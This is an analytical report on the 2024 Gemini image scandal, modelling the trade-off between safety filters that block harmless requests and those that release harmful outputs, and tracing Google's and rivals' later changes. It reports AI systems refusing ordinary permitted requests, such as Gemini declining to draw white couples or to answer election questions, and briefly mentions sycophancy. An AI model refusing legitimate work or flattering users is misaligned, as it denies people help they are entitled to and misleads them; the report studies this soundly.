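| Filter | Harmful outputs released | Harmless requests blocked | Cost before the scandal | Cost after the scandal |
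|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Loose | 30 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |

The developer in this example still counts each harmful output as a loss of 1,000 units, as it did before the backlash. It now releases three times as many of them because the loss from the other error has increased.

The tipping point of 400 depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. If users sent a million harmless requests alongside the same 1,000 harmful ones, the tipping point would rise to 4,000, and the developer would have chosen the loose filter even before the scandal. This is partly why the same filter can do more damage through wrong refusals on a popular chatbot, where nearly everyone asks for something harmless, than on a tool that attracts abuse.

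If a scandal like the one over the Swift images then tripled the cost of a harmful output, the ratio would rise from 200 back to 600, and the developer would return to the strict filter. If both costs rose by the same proportion, neither the ratio nor the filter would change. Developers in early 2024 saw both kinds of scandal within about a month, so it isn't obvious which way the ratio moved for any of them.

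### Three ways to respond

The example's main limitation is that the developer can choose only between two filters. Real companies have at least three ways to respond to a scandal.

A *threshold change* makes an existing safeguard stricter or looser without making it more accurate. Most filters score how likely a request is to be harmful and block everything above a cut-off. Moving the cut-off takes little time or money, but it reduces one kind of error, such as blocking harmless requests, only by increasing the other, letting harmful ones through. The switch from the strict filter to the loose one is a threshold change.

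*Better discrimination* means that the safeguard distinguishes harmful or unsuitable cases from harmless ones more accurately. Suppose a new filter misses only 1% of harmful requests, like the strict filter, and wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless ones, like the loose filter. Its total cost is 12,000 before the scandal and 20,000 after it, so it beats both old filters in either case. The scandal also makes the new filter more worth building, because its saving over the better of the old filters rises from 8,000 units to 20,000. So a scandal about over-refusal can give a company a reason to invest in accuracy, if it is willing to wait. OpenAI made this kind of improvement to its filter for sexual images.

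*Withdrawal* means switching a feature off, either entirely or for one kind of request. Google withdrew the gorilla label in 2015, Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016, and Google withdrew Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024. The system then no longer tries to sort good requests from bad ones, so withdrawal doesn't trade one error for the other.

Google was probably right to pause its feature, although a pause does badly in the model. Switching the example's feature off would block all 100,000 harmless requests, at a cost of 500,000 units after the scandal, compared with 40,000 for the loose filter. But the model gives every wrong refusal the same cost. In practice, few people are offended by a message saying that a feature is unavailable for everyone, while a message telling one couple that their picture would reinforce harmful stereotypes can spread worldwide. If each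 request blocked by the pause cost less than 0.4 units, switching the feature off would cost less than the loose filter. Google also expected the pause to be short. Demis Hassabis, who runs its research division, Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that the company hoped to restore the feature in the "next couple of weeks", according to BNN Bloomberg.

Wrong refusals vary even more in how much they harm a developer than this comparison suggests. Most do almost no harm, and a handful account for nearly all of the publicity. A company could therefore remove most of its own risk by finding and fixing the few refusals that would look worst in a screenshot, such as a refusal to draw one race when the system will draw another. It could leave thousands of ordinary ones alone, so users would notice little difference.

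The model also does not account for the most famous pictures, such as the one of a Black soldier in a Wehrmacht uniform. Gemini did not refuse that request, and whether the picture counts as a harmful output is debatable. The safeguard caused it, so loosening a filter would not have prevented it. To cover such pictures, the sum needs a third term for harmless requests that a safeguard distorts.

Some companies also have less to lose than others. TechCentral reported that Microsoft's small share of the search market, about 3.4% against Google's 91%, had protected its stock from the company's own AI controversies. A small competitor might reasonably have concluded that it had less to fear from either kind of error.

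Anyone trying to find out what companies did next has to distinguish between the three responses. If a new model refuses fewer harmless requests, its developer may have moved a cut-off or built a better filter. The only way to tell is to check whether the model also lets more harmful requests through. Microsoft's changes to Designer leave a similar uncertainty, since the public had no count of how many harmless requests the tightened version refused.

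### Did the public punish caution?

So far, the model is based on the assumption that the backlash increased the penalty for being careful. Many participants would have disagreed, because they thought they were punishing something else. A developer who believed them would draw a different lesson.

Musk thought the offence was ideological. He called Gemini "super racist and sexist", according to Eastern Mirror's *Google Gemini AI is super racist and sexist* (2024), after a user posted an answer saying that white people should acknowledge their privilege. Musk had a commercial interest in criticising Gemini because he was promoting a competing chatbot, but others without that interest reached a similar view.

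Thompson's argument in Stratechery is more careful, partly because he changed his mind. When the complaints were only about images, he accused Google of timidity, writing that the kindest explanation was that it feared criticism. After seeing Gemini's text answers, he reasoned that a company that was merely afraid of controversy would avoid controversial opinions, and Gemini's answers contained them. He therefore blamed Google's culture. He argued that its search monopoly had protected it from the consequences of its assumptions, much as the dominance of Windows had once protected Microsoft, and that some of its employees had come to believe they should tell users what to think.

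The unequal refusals are the best evidence for this reading, because general caution doesn't explain them. But Thompson dismissed timidity too quickly, since a company can fear some critics more than others. Google had spent years answering accusations that its products were racist, and had faced much less pressure over bias against white people. If it tuned Gemini to avoid the criticism it knew, the results would lean in one direction even if nobody at Google had a political programme. Outsiders who see only the outputs can't easily tell whether Google acted from fear of criticism or political conviction.

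If the public was punishing ideology, developers should have changed how their models handle race and politics and left most other refusals as they were. They would have had reason to review their diversity instructions and test their chatbots for political slant, but not to loosen their rules on weapons or self-harm. Thompson also hoped for a market in which companies offered models with different viewpoints and open models competed with all of them.

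Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson blamed a rushed launch and rejected the idea that "wokeness" was the cause. ITPro likewise suggested that Google had rushed its emergency effort to catch up with rivals after ChatGPT. There is good support for this explanation, since the errors were easy to find and Google itself promised more testing before it brought the feature back. Silver, whom Thompson quoted, pointed out that people ordinarily use image generators to request particular groups, such as Vikings or ice hockey players, and asked how anyone had approved the release.

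His question raises a problem for Olson as well as for Google. A tester would have found the problem in an afternoon, so lack of time explains it only if Google did almost no testing of this sort. Otherwise, testers saw the pictures and someone decided they were acceptable. Google published nothing that shows which of these happened. If haste was the cause, competitors should have learned to test for longer and to release new features to small groups first, but they would have had no particular reason to make their finished products less cautious.

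Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, argued in an essay for Time that Google had lacked ethical AI work, and that critics were wrong to think it had done too much. Google had fired her and her co-lead after they wrote a report that, she said, warned about these kinds of problems in systems that generate language. She called the company's strategy "inexpert" and worried that such failures gave the far right ammunition in the culture wars.

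Mitchell's central point is persuasive, though readers should allow for her grievance against Google and the fact that she was defending her own profession. Someone who had thought seriously about fairness in image generators would have asked when a varied set of people is appropriate. OpenAI had asked that question and published its answer in October 2023. A company might vary everyone regardless of context if it knew that lack of diversity was a problem but had not worked out why. Her account overlaps with Olson's, but it implies that extra weeks of testing would not have been enough without people who knew what to test for. A developer who accepted it would hire more of these specialists and try to make its models better at judging context, which would reduce false pictures and foolish refusals while keeping the protections against stereotypes.

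The backlash was most likely against a particular kind of caution, applied unequally and without regard to the facts. The complaints that spread were about race, history and politics. Gemini's filters against explicit images and pictures of named people drew no comparable outcry, although they must also have blocked some harmless requests. The goldfish advert is the closest thing to a complaint about caution in general, and people shared it mostly as a joke.

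Developers could still have learned the broader lesson. It is difficult to build a system that applies diversity only when appropriate, and harder to prove that a chatbot has no political slant. Lowering a cut-off so that the model refuses less is easy, and a company can announce the result as a percentage. An executive who had watched the backlash against Google and wanted to be seen to respond might well have started by reducing refusals, even if few of the critics had asked for that.

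## What did Google change afterwards?

Google first responded to the scandal by switching off Gemini's ability to generate images of people for six months. This made Gemini refuse many more requests, even though the backlash was against excessive refusals. Google also made several of the changes it had promised to how it tests and launches products, but rarely mentioned the scandal when making them.

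### What Pichai promised

Pichai sent his memo to staff on the evening of 27 February 2024. Semafor published the full text in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024), and Google confirmed that it was genuine. NPR also reviewed the memo, according to Michigan Public (2024).

Pichai promised a review of what had happened, structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, stronger evaluations and red-teaming, and "technical recommendations". He claimed that Google's fixes had already brought "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts".

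Only the technical recommendations clearly concern the models. The other measures concern how Google decides a product is ready. The memo doesn't mention refusals, although four days earlier Raghavan had named over-refusal as one of the two faults. Pichai wrote about answers that caused offence or showed bias, and a company can reduce those by making its model refuse more often.

His emphasis on process fits what sources told Bloomberg. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024), they said Google had approved images of people after several internal reviews, but had not tested every way the feature might give unexpected results. If that is right, Google's reviews were too narrow.

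Albergotti thought the problem was smaller than the memo implied. He believed Google had moved unusually fast and made technical errors in the guardrails on top of the model, and that no one had intended it to produce images such as a female pope. If he was right, Google needed a better-designed safeguard more than a new structure.

### The April reorganisation

On 18 April 2024, Pichai announced structural changes in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees that Google also published. He moved the responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind so that they would be closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming and broader evaluations. Pichai wrote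 that these steps should help ensure that responses were accurate and "responsive to our users' prompts".

This matches the memo's promises on structure, launches and testing quite closely. The stated aim also covers both faults, since a picture of a female pope is inaccurate and a refusal to draw a white couple is unresponsive.

Pichai never mentions Gemini's images in his note on the reorganisation. He presented it as the continuation of a year's work to simplify the company and speed it up. Much of it had little to do with safeguards, such as the merger of the teams responsible for Android and for Google's own devices. He wrote that he had been discussing the new role of Hiroshi Lockheimer, who ran Android, for "many months", so at least that part predated the scandal. Google may have moved the responsibility teams in response to the scandal, or it may have planned to do so anyway. The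 scandal is a more likely cause of the new launch requirements and extra red-teaming, because Pichai had promised both in February.

The note ended with a statement to employees that Google was not a place to "debate politics". Google had fired 28 employees that week over sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. That is a more likely reason for the statement than a concession to critics such as Thompson, who had wanted Google to remove employees with a political programme.

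Google also cut some of the staff whose work it was promising to strengthen. Bloomberg reported at the start of March 2024 that the company was laying off fewer than ten people from a trust and safety team of about 250, while their colleagues worked long hours on Gemini's problems. The cuts were too small to show a retreat from safety work, but the timing was odd because Pichai's memo came the same week.

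### Six months without people

On 26 February, Hassabis hoped to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people within a couple of weeks, but it took about 26 weeks. Google announced the feature's return on 28 August 2024, together with Imagen 3, the successor to the model that had generated the inaccurate images.

Subscribers to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise got early access to the feature, starting in English. People who didn't pay had to wait longer, although the feature had been free in February. Google continued to bar photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of children, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The bar on identifiable people largely continued the filter against named people that Google described at the original launch.

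Google did not explain why the pause had lasted so long. Hassabis may have been expecting a fix that could be done in a couple of weeks, such as rewriting an instruction or moving a filter's cut-off. Teaching a system to tell "a farmer" from "a pope" and testing it across thousands of prompts takes longer. Google may also have preferred to wait for Imagen 3, which it had announced in May, rather than repair a model it was about to replace.

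Google also had little reason to hurry, because the pause applied equally to all users and another inaccurate image after the relaunch would have been far more embarrassing. Releasing the feature first to paying users in one language also reduced that risk, because fewer people could look for mistakes.

In the August announcement, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles. These nearly match the promises in Pichai's memo. The announcement is the best evidence that Google applied those promises to the feature that had failed, but it is Google's own account. Google did not publish counts of false pictures or wrong refusals before and after the repair, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate safeguard.

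### Election questions

Gemini also declined many questions about elections in 2024, but Google had announced this policy two months before the complaints about Gemini's images. In a December 2023 post about the coming US elections, Google said that from early 2024 it would restrict the election questions that Bard and its experimental AI search would answer. It gave caution as the reason.

The confusion arises because Google repeated the policy on 12 March 2024, two weeks after Pichai's memo, in a post about India's general election. News outlets reported the restriction while the image scandal was still recent, although Google was carrying out an earlier decision.

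The scandal may have made the restriction last longer. In March 2025, four months after the US election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined to discuss elections and political figures, and at one point would not name the sitting president and vice-president. Google had learned from the answers about Musk and Hitler how much trouble a single political reply could cause, which gave it a reason to keep the restriction. But Google did not give that reason, and it had been cautious about elections before the scandal.

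How Gemini handles such questions in late 2026 is less clear. Google's 2026 model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash include no test of answers to election questions.

### What the image models allow now

Google has since moved image generation in Gemini to a family of models nicknamed Nano Banana. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) says Google released the original in August 2025, a Pro version that November and Nano Banana 2 on 26 February 2026. The family's newest entry in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of technical summaries, is for Nano Banana 2.1 and is dated October 2026.

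Google has considerably relaxed its August 2024 rule against photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. With Nano Banana 2, users can generate pictures of friends and relatives from their own Google Photos library, according to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*. Users must first give Google access to the library, but they may not have asked the people in the photos.

Google's general policy on generative AI still prohibits sexual images of people made without their consent, and impersonation intended to deceive. Google DeepMind also tests Nano Banana 2 for content safety, including child safety, and for "representation", which presumably covers the range of people it draws. Some filters still block harmless requests. Users complained in *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that they could no longer generate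 ordinary pictures of sleepwear.

The newer models' design should help them depict history accurately. Imagen 2 was separate from the chatbot, but Nano Banana is built on Gemini, so the image generator now has a language model's knowledge of historical subjects such as popes. Raisinghani advertised "advanced world knowledge" as a strength of Nano Banana 2. But Google DeepMind's model card for that release, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, listed world knowledge and factuality among the areas where the model was still limited. Wan and colleagues also found that knowledge does not guarantee accuracy if a model is still instructed to make its images diverse.

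Google may have dealt with that problem through its instructions. In its annual account of its responsible AI work, Google (2026) listed "conditional system instructions" among the protections around its models. These apply only in certain circumstances, so one could limit diversification to open-ended prompts. Google described them only in general terms, though, and did not mention race or history.

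### Counting unjustified refusals

In the model cards for new releases, Google compares each model with an older one on an automated test, but it does not publish how often Gemini refuses ordinary harmless requests. Google calls over-refusals "unjustified refusals" and tests whether a model will respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe. It also scores tone, meaning how objective the model sounds on sensitive topics. Tone was part of the complaint in 2024 because users had received a lecture about stereotypes along with the refusal.

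The scandal does not seem to have made Gemini's text answers less cautious at first. Google began releasing Gemini 2.0, its first new generation after the pause, in December 2024. In the technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), Google acknowledged that the 2.0 models were safer than Gemini 1.5 but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Google trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer of them, so if the backlash did lead it to reduce refusals, the change took more than a year to appear.

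Part of that correction reduced safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content rules more often than 2.0 Flash had, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts containing an image, according to the Greek site Liberal.gr's account of *TechCrunch* reporting from May 2025. The newer model was also much less likely to refuse prompts on SpeechMap, a benchmark of controversial prompts. Fewer refusals together with more violations are consistent with a change in the refusal threshold. Google attributed some of the violations to false positives in its tests, but conceded that the model sometimes produced prohibited content when a user explicitly asked for it.

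The model cards for Gemini 3 give separate figures for unjustified refusals. Negative figures show improvement for refusals and violations, while positive figures show improvement for tone.

| New model | Compared with | Unjustified refusals | Text safety violations | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −10.4 | −3.1 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 Pro | −0.08 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
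| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +0.84 | +1.17 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | +1.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports the largest improvement by far. Unjustified refusals fell by 10.4, and violations fell by 3.1 on text prompts and 2.3 on prompts with images. Violations in other languages were almost unchanged. Together, these figures suggest that the model became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

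The changes after that are small. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) shows almost no change. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) shows slightly worse results on both measures, with more refusals and more violations. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports another rise in refusals and 5.4 points more violations in languages other than English.

These figures are differences in percentage points, at least in the 2026 cards, so they do not show how often each model wrongly refused. A drop of 10.4 points could be from 12% of the test prompts to 1.6%, which would nearly eliminate wrong refusals, or from 40% to 29.6%, which would leave most of them in place. If the Gemini 3 Flash figure is also in percentage points, 2.5 Flash must have wrongly refused at least 10.4% of the prompts, since the rate cannot fall below zero, even though it belonged to the generation that Google had trained to refuse less.

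Google DeepMind wrote that it had kept unjustified refusals "low" in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used the same word in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and again for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. Readers have to take this on trust, because a score that only compares two models cannot show whether either one rarely refuses.

Readers also can't add the differences together to follow Gemini over several years, because Google regularly changes the test prompts and the automated grader. Google warns in the 2026 cards that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. It described the tone test as covering the model's refusals in August 2026 and its responses in September. The footnotes on tone also name a different comparison model from the one at the head of the column.

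Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Google does not state how many prompts it uses or give a margin of error. For example, if it used 1,000 prompts, each model wrongly refused about 10% of them, and the two results were independent, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 1.3 points, which is more than the rise reported for 3.8 Flash. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce this variation.

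The prompts are also borderline by design, so the result does not measure how often Gemini refuses everyday requests. These Gemini 3 models produce only text, so none of the figures in the table measures how often Gemini declines to draw someone.

Outsiders have criticised Google's reporting before. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out late and lacked details such as red-teaming results. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that this suggested Google had not finished its safety testing before releasing the model. He said Google might instead have finished the tests and been waiting for the full release to publish the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it includes more essential information than earlier cards.

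The comparisons became harder to follow with Gemini 4. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator thezvi summarised the model's safety, tone and refusal scores as "number is better". He also complained that Google compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever one Argon beat. His clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, so the objection may not apply to the refusal score. Google also claimed that Argon used fewer unnecessary caveats in conversation, according to El Balad's Egyptian launch report, *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*.

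Google soon announced Argon's replacement in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* on 18 November 2026. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Neon hardly ever refuses legitimate requests, but gave no figure. The claim appears in a passage about cybersecurity, so it may concern requests to find software flaws more than requests about race or history.

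### Which changes Google linked to the episode

| Change | Kind of response | Google's stated link to the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on images of people, February 2024 | Withdrawal | Direct |
| Limits on election answers | Withdrawal | None, since Google announced them earlier |
| Launch requirements and more red-teaming, April 2024 | Preparation for better discrimination | Promised in Pichai's memo, but not mentioned in April |
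| Return of people on Imagen 3, August 2024 | Better discrimination, by Google's account, with some subjects still withdrawn | Fulfilled Raghavan's promise to test before the return |
| Fewer refusals in Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Threshold change, at least in part | None |
| Fewer unjustified refusals in Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Better discrimination | None |

The reorganisation of the responsibility teams fits none of the three kinds, because moving people between departments doesn't by itself change any safeguard. It could equally have led to better discrimination or helped Google tighten its filters.

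Google explicitly linked changes to the backlash only in 2024, and those changes concerned images, testing and launches. It described the later reductions in text refusals as an effort to be more helpful. That description is weak evidence that the scandal played no part, since a company has little to gain from reminding customers of an embarrassing launch. But Google had another reason to reduce refusals, because by its own account Gemini 2.0 was refusing harmless requests.

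## What did the makers of other image generators do?

Image generators made by Meta and Adobe also varied people's race or sex when the prompt had already settled it. Reporters got much the same historically false pictures from them in the three weeks after Google paused Gemini's pictures of people. The two companies make a useful comparison with Google because they had the same fault but faced nothing like its backlash, and so had less to fear from it. OpenAI later published far more than either of them about how varied its pictures were and how often its image tools refused requests.

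### The same errors at Meta and Adobe

Meta's image generator, Imagine, was available in private messages on Instagram and Facebook and on its own website. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) described tests from 1 March, eight days after Google's pause. Many of Imagine's pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group, and the prompt "a group of people in American colonial times" produced images of Asian women. Imagine did not respond to a request for a pope, but a request for a group of popes produced images of Black popes. A request for professional American football players produced only images of women.

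Pictures of only women, or only Asian women, are not diverse either. Meta may have been adding a single description to each request, which would make everyone in a group alike, but that is a guess. The company did not immediately comment. Axios also found that Imagine, at least on Instagram, produced no image if the prompt contained "Nazi" or "slave". Blocking "Nazi" would have prevented some of the pictures that embarrassed Google, but both blocks must also have hindered teachers who wanted pictures for history lessons.

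Meta seems to have changed something over the weekend. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) reported that by Monday 4 March the same prompts gave less inaccurate results, and that Imagine now ignored every request for a pope. Meta apparently chose to stop generating popes altogether. It may have taught the system to treat the colonists and the Founding Fathers as exceptions, or it may have reduced diversification generally, and a handful of new pictures isn't enough to tell which. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the improvement. If Meta did act, it took three days at most, which is long enough to rewrite an instruction or extend a list of blocked words but probably too short to retrain a model.

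Adobe's image generator, Firefly, already had a similar fault. In *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) tested it with the kinds of prompts that had caused problems for Gemini. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. When he asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, only one of the four pictures matched, and the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

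The comic-book request is arguably the worst of these failures, because the prompt stated the man's age, race and sex, so the system needed no knowledge of history to get them right. Albergotti also found that Adobe customers had complained about the problem in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini episode. One was drawing a comic with an elderly white man in it and kept getting a mix of races. Another blamed "the woke religion". The problem was still there ten months after those complaints. Albergotti observed that Adobe had a lower profile than Google and had not become a political target, which would help to explain why it had felt so little pressure to fix the problem.

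Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". It conceded that the pictures were "inadvertently off base" and said it could fix such problems by retraining its models or adjusting its filters. Adobe did not announce a pause in its statement. The point about historical events is fair for a design tool, but it doesn't apply to the man in the comic, who was neither photorealistic nor historical.

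These results are evidence against the idea that something peculiar to Google caused Gemini's pictures. Adobe trained Firefly on stock, licensed and public-domain images, so the two companies used different training data, and Albergotti described Adobe as a more traditional company with little employee activism. Ben Thompson had blamed Google's culture, but mainly because of Gemini's written answers, which Firefly doesn't produce. A safeguard that ignores context is enough to explain the pictures.

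### A test for both errors

In March 2024, reporters were looking for only one of the two possible errors. The July 2025 paper *Beyond Overcorrection* introduced DivBench, a benchmark that measures both.

DivBench has 60 prompts. Twenty of them, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave race and sex open. Another 20 imply a sex by definition ("actress"), by rule ("pope") or by historical record ("president of the United States"). The last 20, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person", imply a race. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each of nine models. A separate AI model then sorted the people in the images by sex and into four racial groups.

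The researchers compared the groups that each model drew with the groups that belonged there. *Precision* is the share of the groups drawn that belong, so over-diversification lowers it. *Recall* is the share of the groups belonging there that the model drew, so under-diversification lowers it. For sex alone, the two prompts at the centre of the dispute work out like this:

| Prompt | Who belongs | Who the model draws | Precision | Recall |
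|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Men | Men | 1 | 1 |
| Pope | Men | Men and women | 1/2 | 1 |
| CEO | Men and women | Men | 1 | 1/2 |
| CEO | Men and women | Men and women | 1 | 1 |

DivBench combines precision and recall into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model that draws only male CEOs gets 0.67, as does one that draws popes of both sexes. DivBench therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, but only the second kind made headlines in February 2024.

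On the simplest reading of these formulas, a group counts as present however few pictures show it. A single woman would halve the precision for 100 pictures of popes and be enough for full recall in 100 pictures of CEOs. Low recall would be worse than it sounds, because it would mean that whole groups failed to appear in 100 attempts. Some of the labels are also debatable. The researchers list "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that fix a person's race, but people of many races have won medals at recent Olympic Games.

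Nearly all the models had high precision, but recall varied widely. Google's Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion and the FLUX models from the German company Black Forest Labs all showed much less variety than the open prompts allowed. Firefly over-diversified more than the others, but it also had the highest recall of the nine models and the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It still had the fault Albergotti had described in his article 16 months before the test was published.

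High precision does not prove that a model takes context into account. A generator that always drew a white man would get "pope" right by accident, though it would fail on "nun" and "samurai". A model can also avoid over-diversifying because its developer added no diversification.

The paper wrongly attributes the false pictures of February 2024 to Imagen 3. Gemini was using Imagen 2 at the time, and Google introduced Imagen 3 to Gemini that August, when it let the chatbot generate images of people again. The paper's scores for Imagen 3 therefore describe Google's technology after the fix. They may show little variety because Google had stopped over-diversifying, or because the model was tested without whatever instructions the Gemini chatbot adds.

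The researchers then tried to make Stable Diffusion 3.5's images more varied without causing new errors. Their crudest method steered each image towards a randomly chosen sex and race, whatever the prompt. The other two methods first had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence describing the face of, for example, a pope, including the possible sexes and descent. They repeated this several times and used the most common answer, so that the system would vary CEOs but keep popes male. One method used that answer to steer the image model, and the other added it to the prompt.

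Rewriting the prompt gave the best precision and recall, beating the unmodified model on both. Random steering had lower precision. The result for rewriting agrees with what Wan and colleagues found when they added retrieved facts to historical prompts. The test used only sixty prompts, and a language model will know most of the facts that the researchers looked up for their labels. But a developer that already had a language model in front of its generator, as Google did in February 2024, could have tried this without inventing anything.

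### How varied are newer models?

Audits of later models mostly find too little variety. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. He used four prompts that didn't describe the person, such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt with each model. Software classified 95.9% of the people in Google's images as white and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's. It classified no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

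Two years earlier, users had accused Google of refusing to draw white people. The reversal is striking, but Balestri accessed both models through their programming interfaces, so any diversity instructions in the Gemini or ChatGPT apps may not have applied. Race classifiers are also imprecise. The people in Google's images had darker and more varied skin than those in OpenAI's, though Balestri thinks the women's makeup may explain part of the difference.

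Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "A human being" produced men in 99.2% of images, and "someone" produced women in 72.5%. A deliberate safeguard would be unlikely to produce these patterns, which look like unintended effects of training.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tested models including Imagen 4 Fast, a cheaper version of the model that followed Imagen 3. The researchers used 150 prompts that named an occupation, a surname or an American place, with 100 images for each. Compared with census figures, Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than FLUX or Stable Diffusion did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. The researchers chose fast, inexpensive models to try out their method, so Google's more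 capable models may do better. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which used ten images per occupation from each model, also found that light skin dominated in most of the 12 occupations it tested.

Users who ask for diversity don't reliably get it. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested five generators with plain prompts for jobs and with prompts worded to encourage diversity. The diversity wording made DALL·E 3's chief executives 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white, but also 100% female. Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured white people on plain prompts but often overcorrected on the diversity prompts, showing few or no white people in several occupations. Musk had called Gemini racist for similar results, which it produced without users asking for diversity.

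Counting groups also misses differences in how a model draws them, so a generator could reach perfect recall on DivBench and still make some groups more attractive than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) named the race or nationality in every prompt and scored the faces for attractiveness with software trained on human ratings. On both main measures, all 27 generators produced higher-scoring faces for people described as white than for people described as Black or Nigerian. The software might favour white faces, so they also ran it on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces was wider in the generated images: 0.61 standard deviations, against 0.23 in the photographs, on one measure, and 0.74 against 0.38 on the other.

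### OpenAI reported more variety

OpenAI's figures don't fit the trend. In March 2025, it gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into GPT-4o, to succeed DALL·E 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compared the two on open prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". The share of people shown as white fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with the new generator, and the share shown as Black rose from zero to 19%. The share shown as men fell only from 86% to 79%.

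OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and counted how many prompts produced more than one race or more than one sex. The share producing more than one race rose from 52% to 85%. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because even if only one picture in ten showed a person from a different group, a set of 20 would contain at least one such picture 88% of the time. The share producing more than one sex rose from 35% to 46%, so more than half of the prompts still gave 20 pictures of the same sex. An overall mix of 79% men and 21% women can obscure this if some roles come out all male and others all female.

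In the same document, OpenAI reported a test for over-diversification, which it called "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". The test uses prompts that imply a person's traits without stating them, and one of its two examples is "the founding fathers". DALL·E 3 drew the expected people 92% of the time and the new generator 97%. If errors are independent, a user who made four such pictures would have about a 28% chance of at least one error with DALL·E 3 and 11% with the new generator. When users do state a race or sex, OpenAI wants the model to follow the prompt, even if the result is historically false.

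OpenAI did not mention Gemini in the document, but the choice of the Founding Fathers suggests that it had Google's pictures in mind. The two results together are also the clearest case of any company getting better at telling when to diversify images and when not to. Turning diversification down would produce fewer inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers but more white doctors, whereas OpenAI reported fewer of both. But it gave no sample size for the historical test, and it wrote and graded the test itself.

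### Did the backlash reduce variety?

DivBench reports only measurements taken after the backlash. Without earlier ones for comparison, it can't show on its own that developers abandoned diversification because of what happened to Google.

Stable Diffusion partly avoids this problem because anyone can download its early versions, and a file from 2022 works the same way in 2025 as it did when it came out. DivBench included versions 1.5 and 2, both from 2022, and found that they lacked variety, as the later models did. Naik and Nushi had found the same lack of variety in 2023, and Google's researchers had found it in the first Imagen in 2022. So low variety in image models without a safeguard on top predates the backlash. Alvero and colleagues tested generators released from 2022 to 2026 and found the racial ordering in all of them, which also suggests that the problem has deeper causes than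 one scandal.

A retreat is more plausible at Google, which was deliberately adding variety to Gemini's pictures in February 2024. The models it has offered since then show hardly any variety when researchers test them directly. But nobody published a count of how varied Gemini's pictures of farmers and doctors were before the pause, and the later tests may have bypassed the part of the product where Google would apply such a safeguard.

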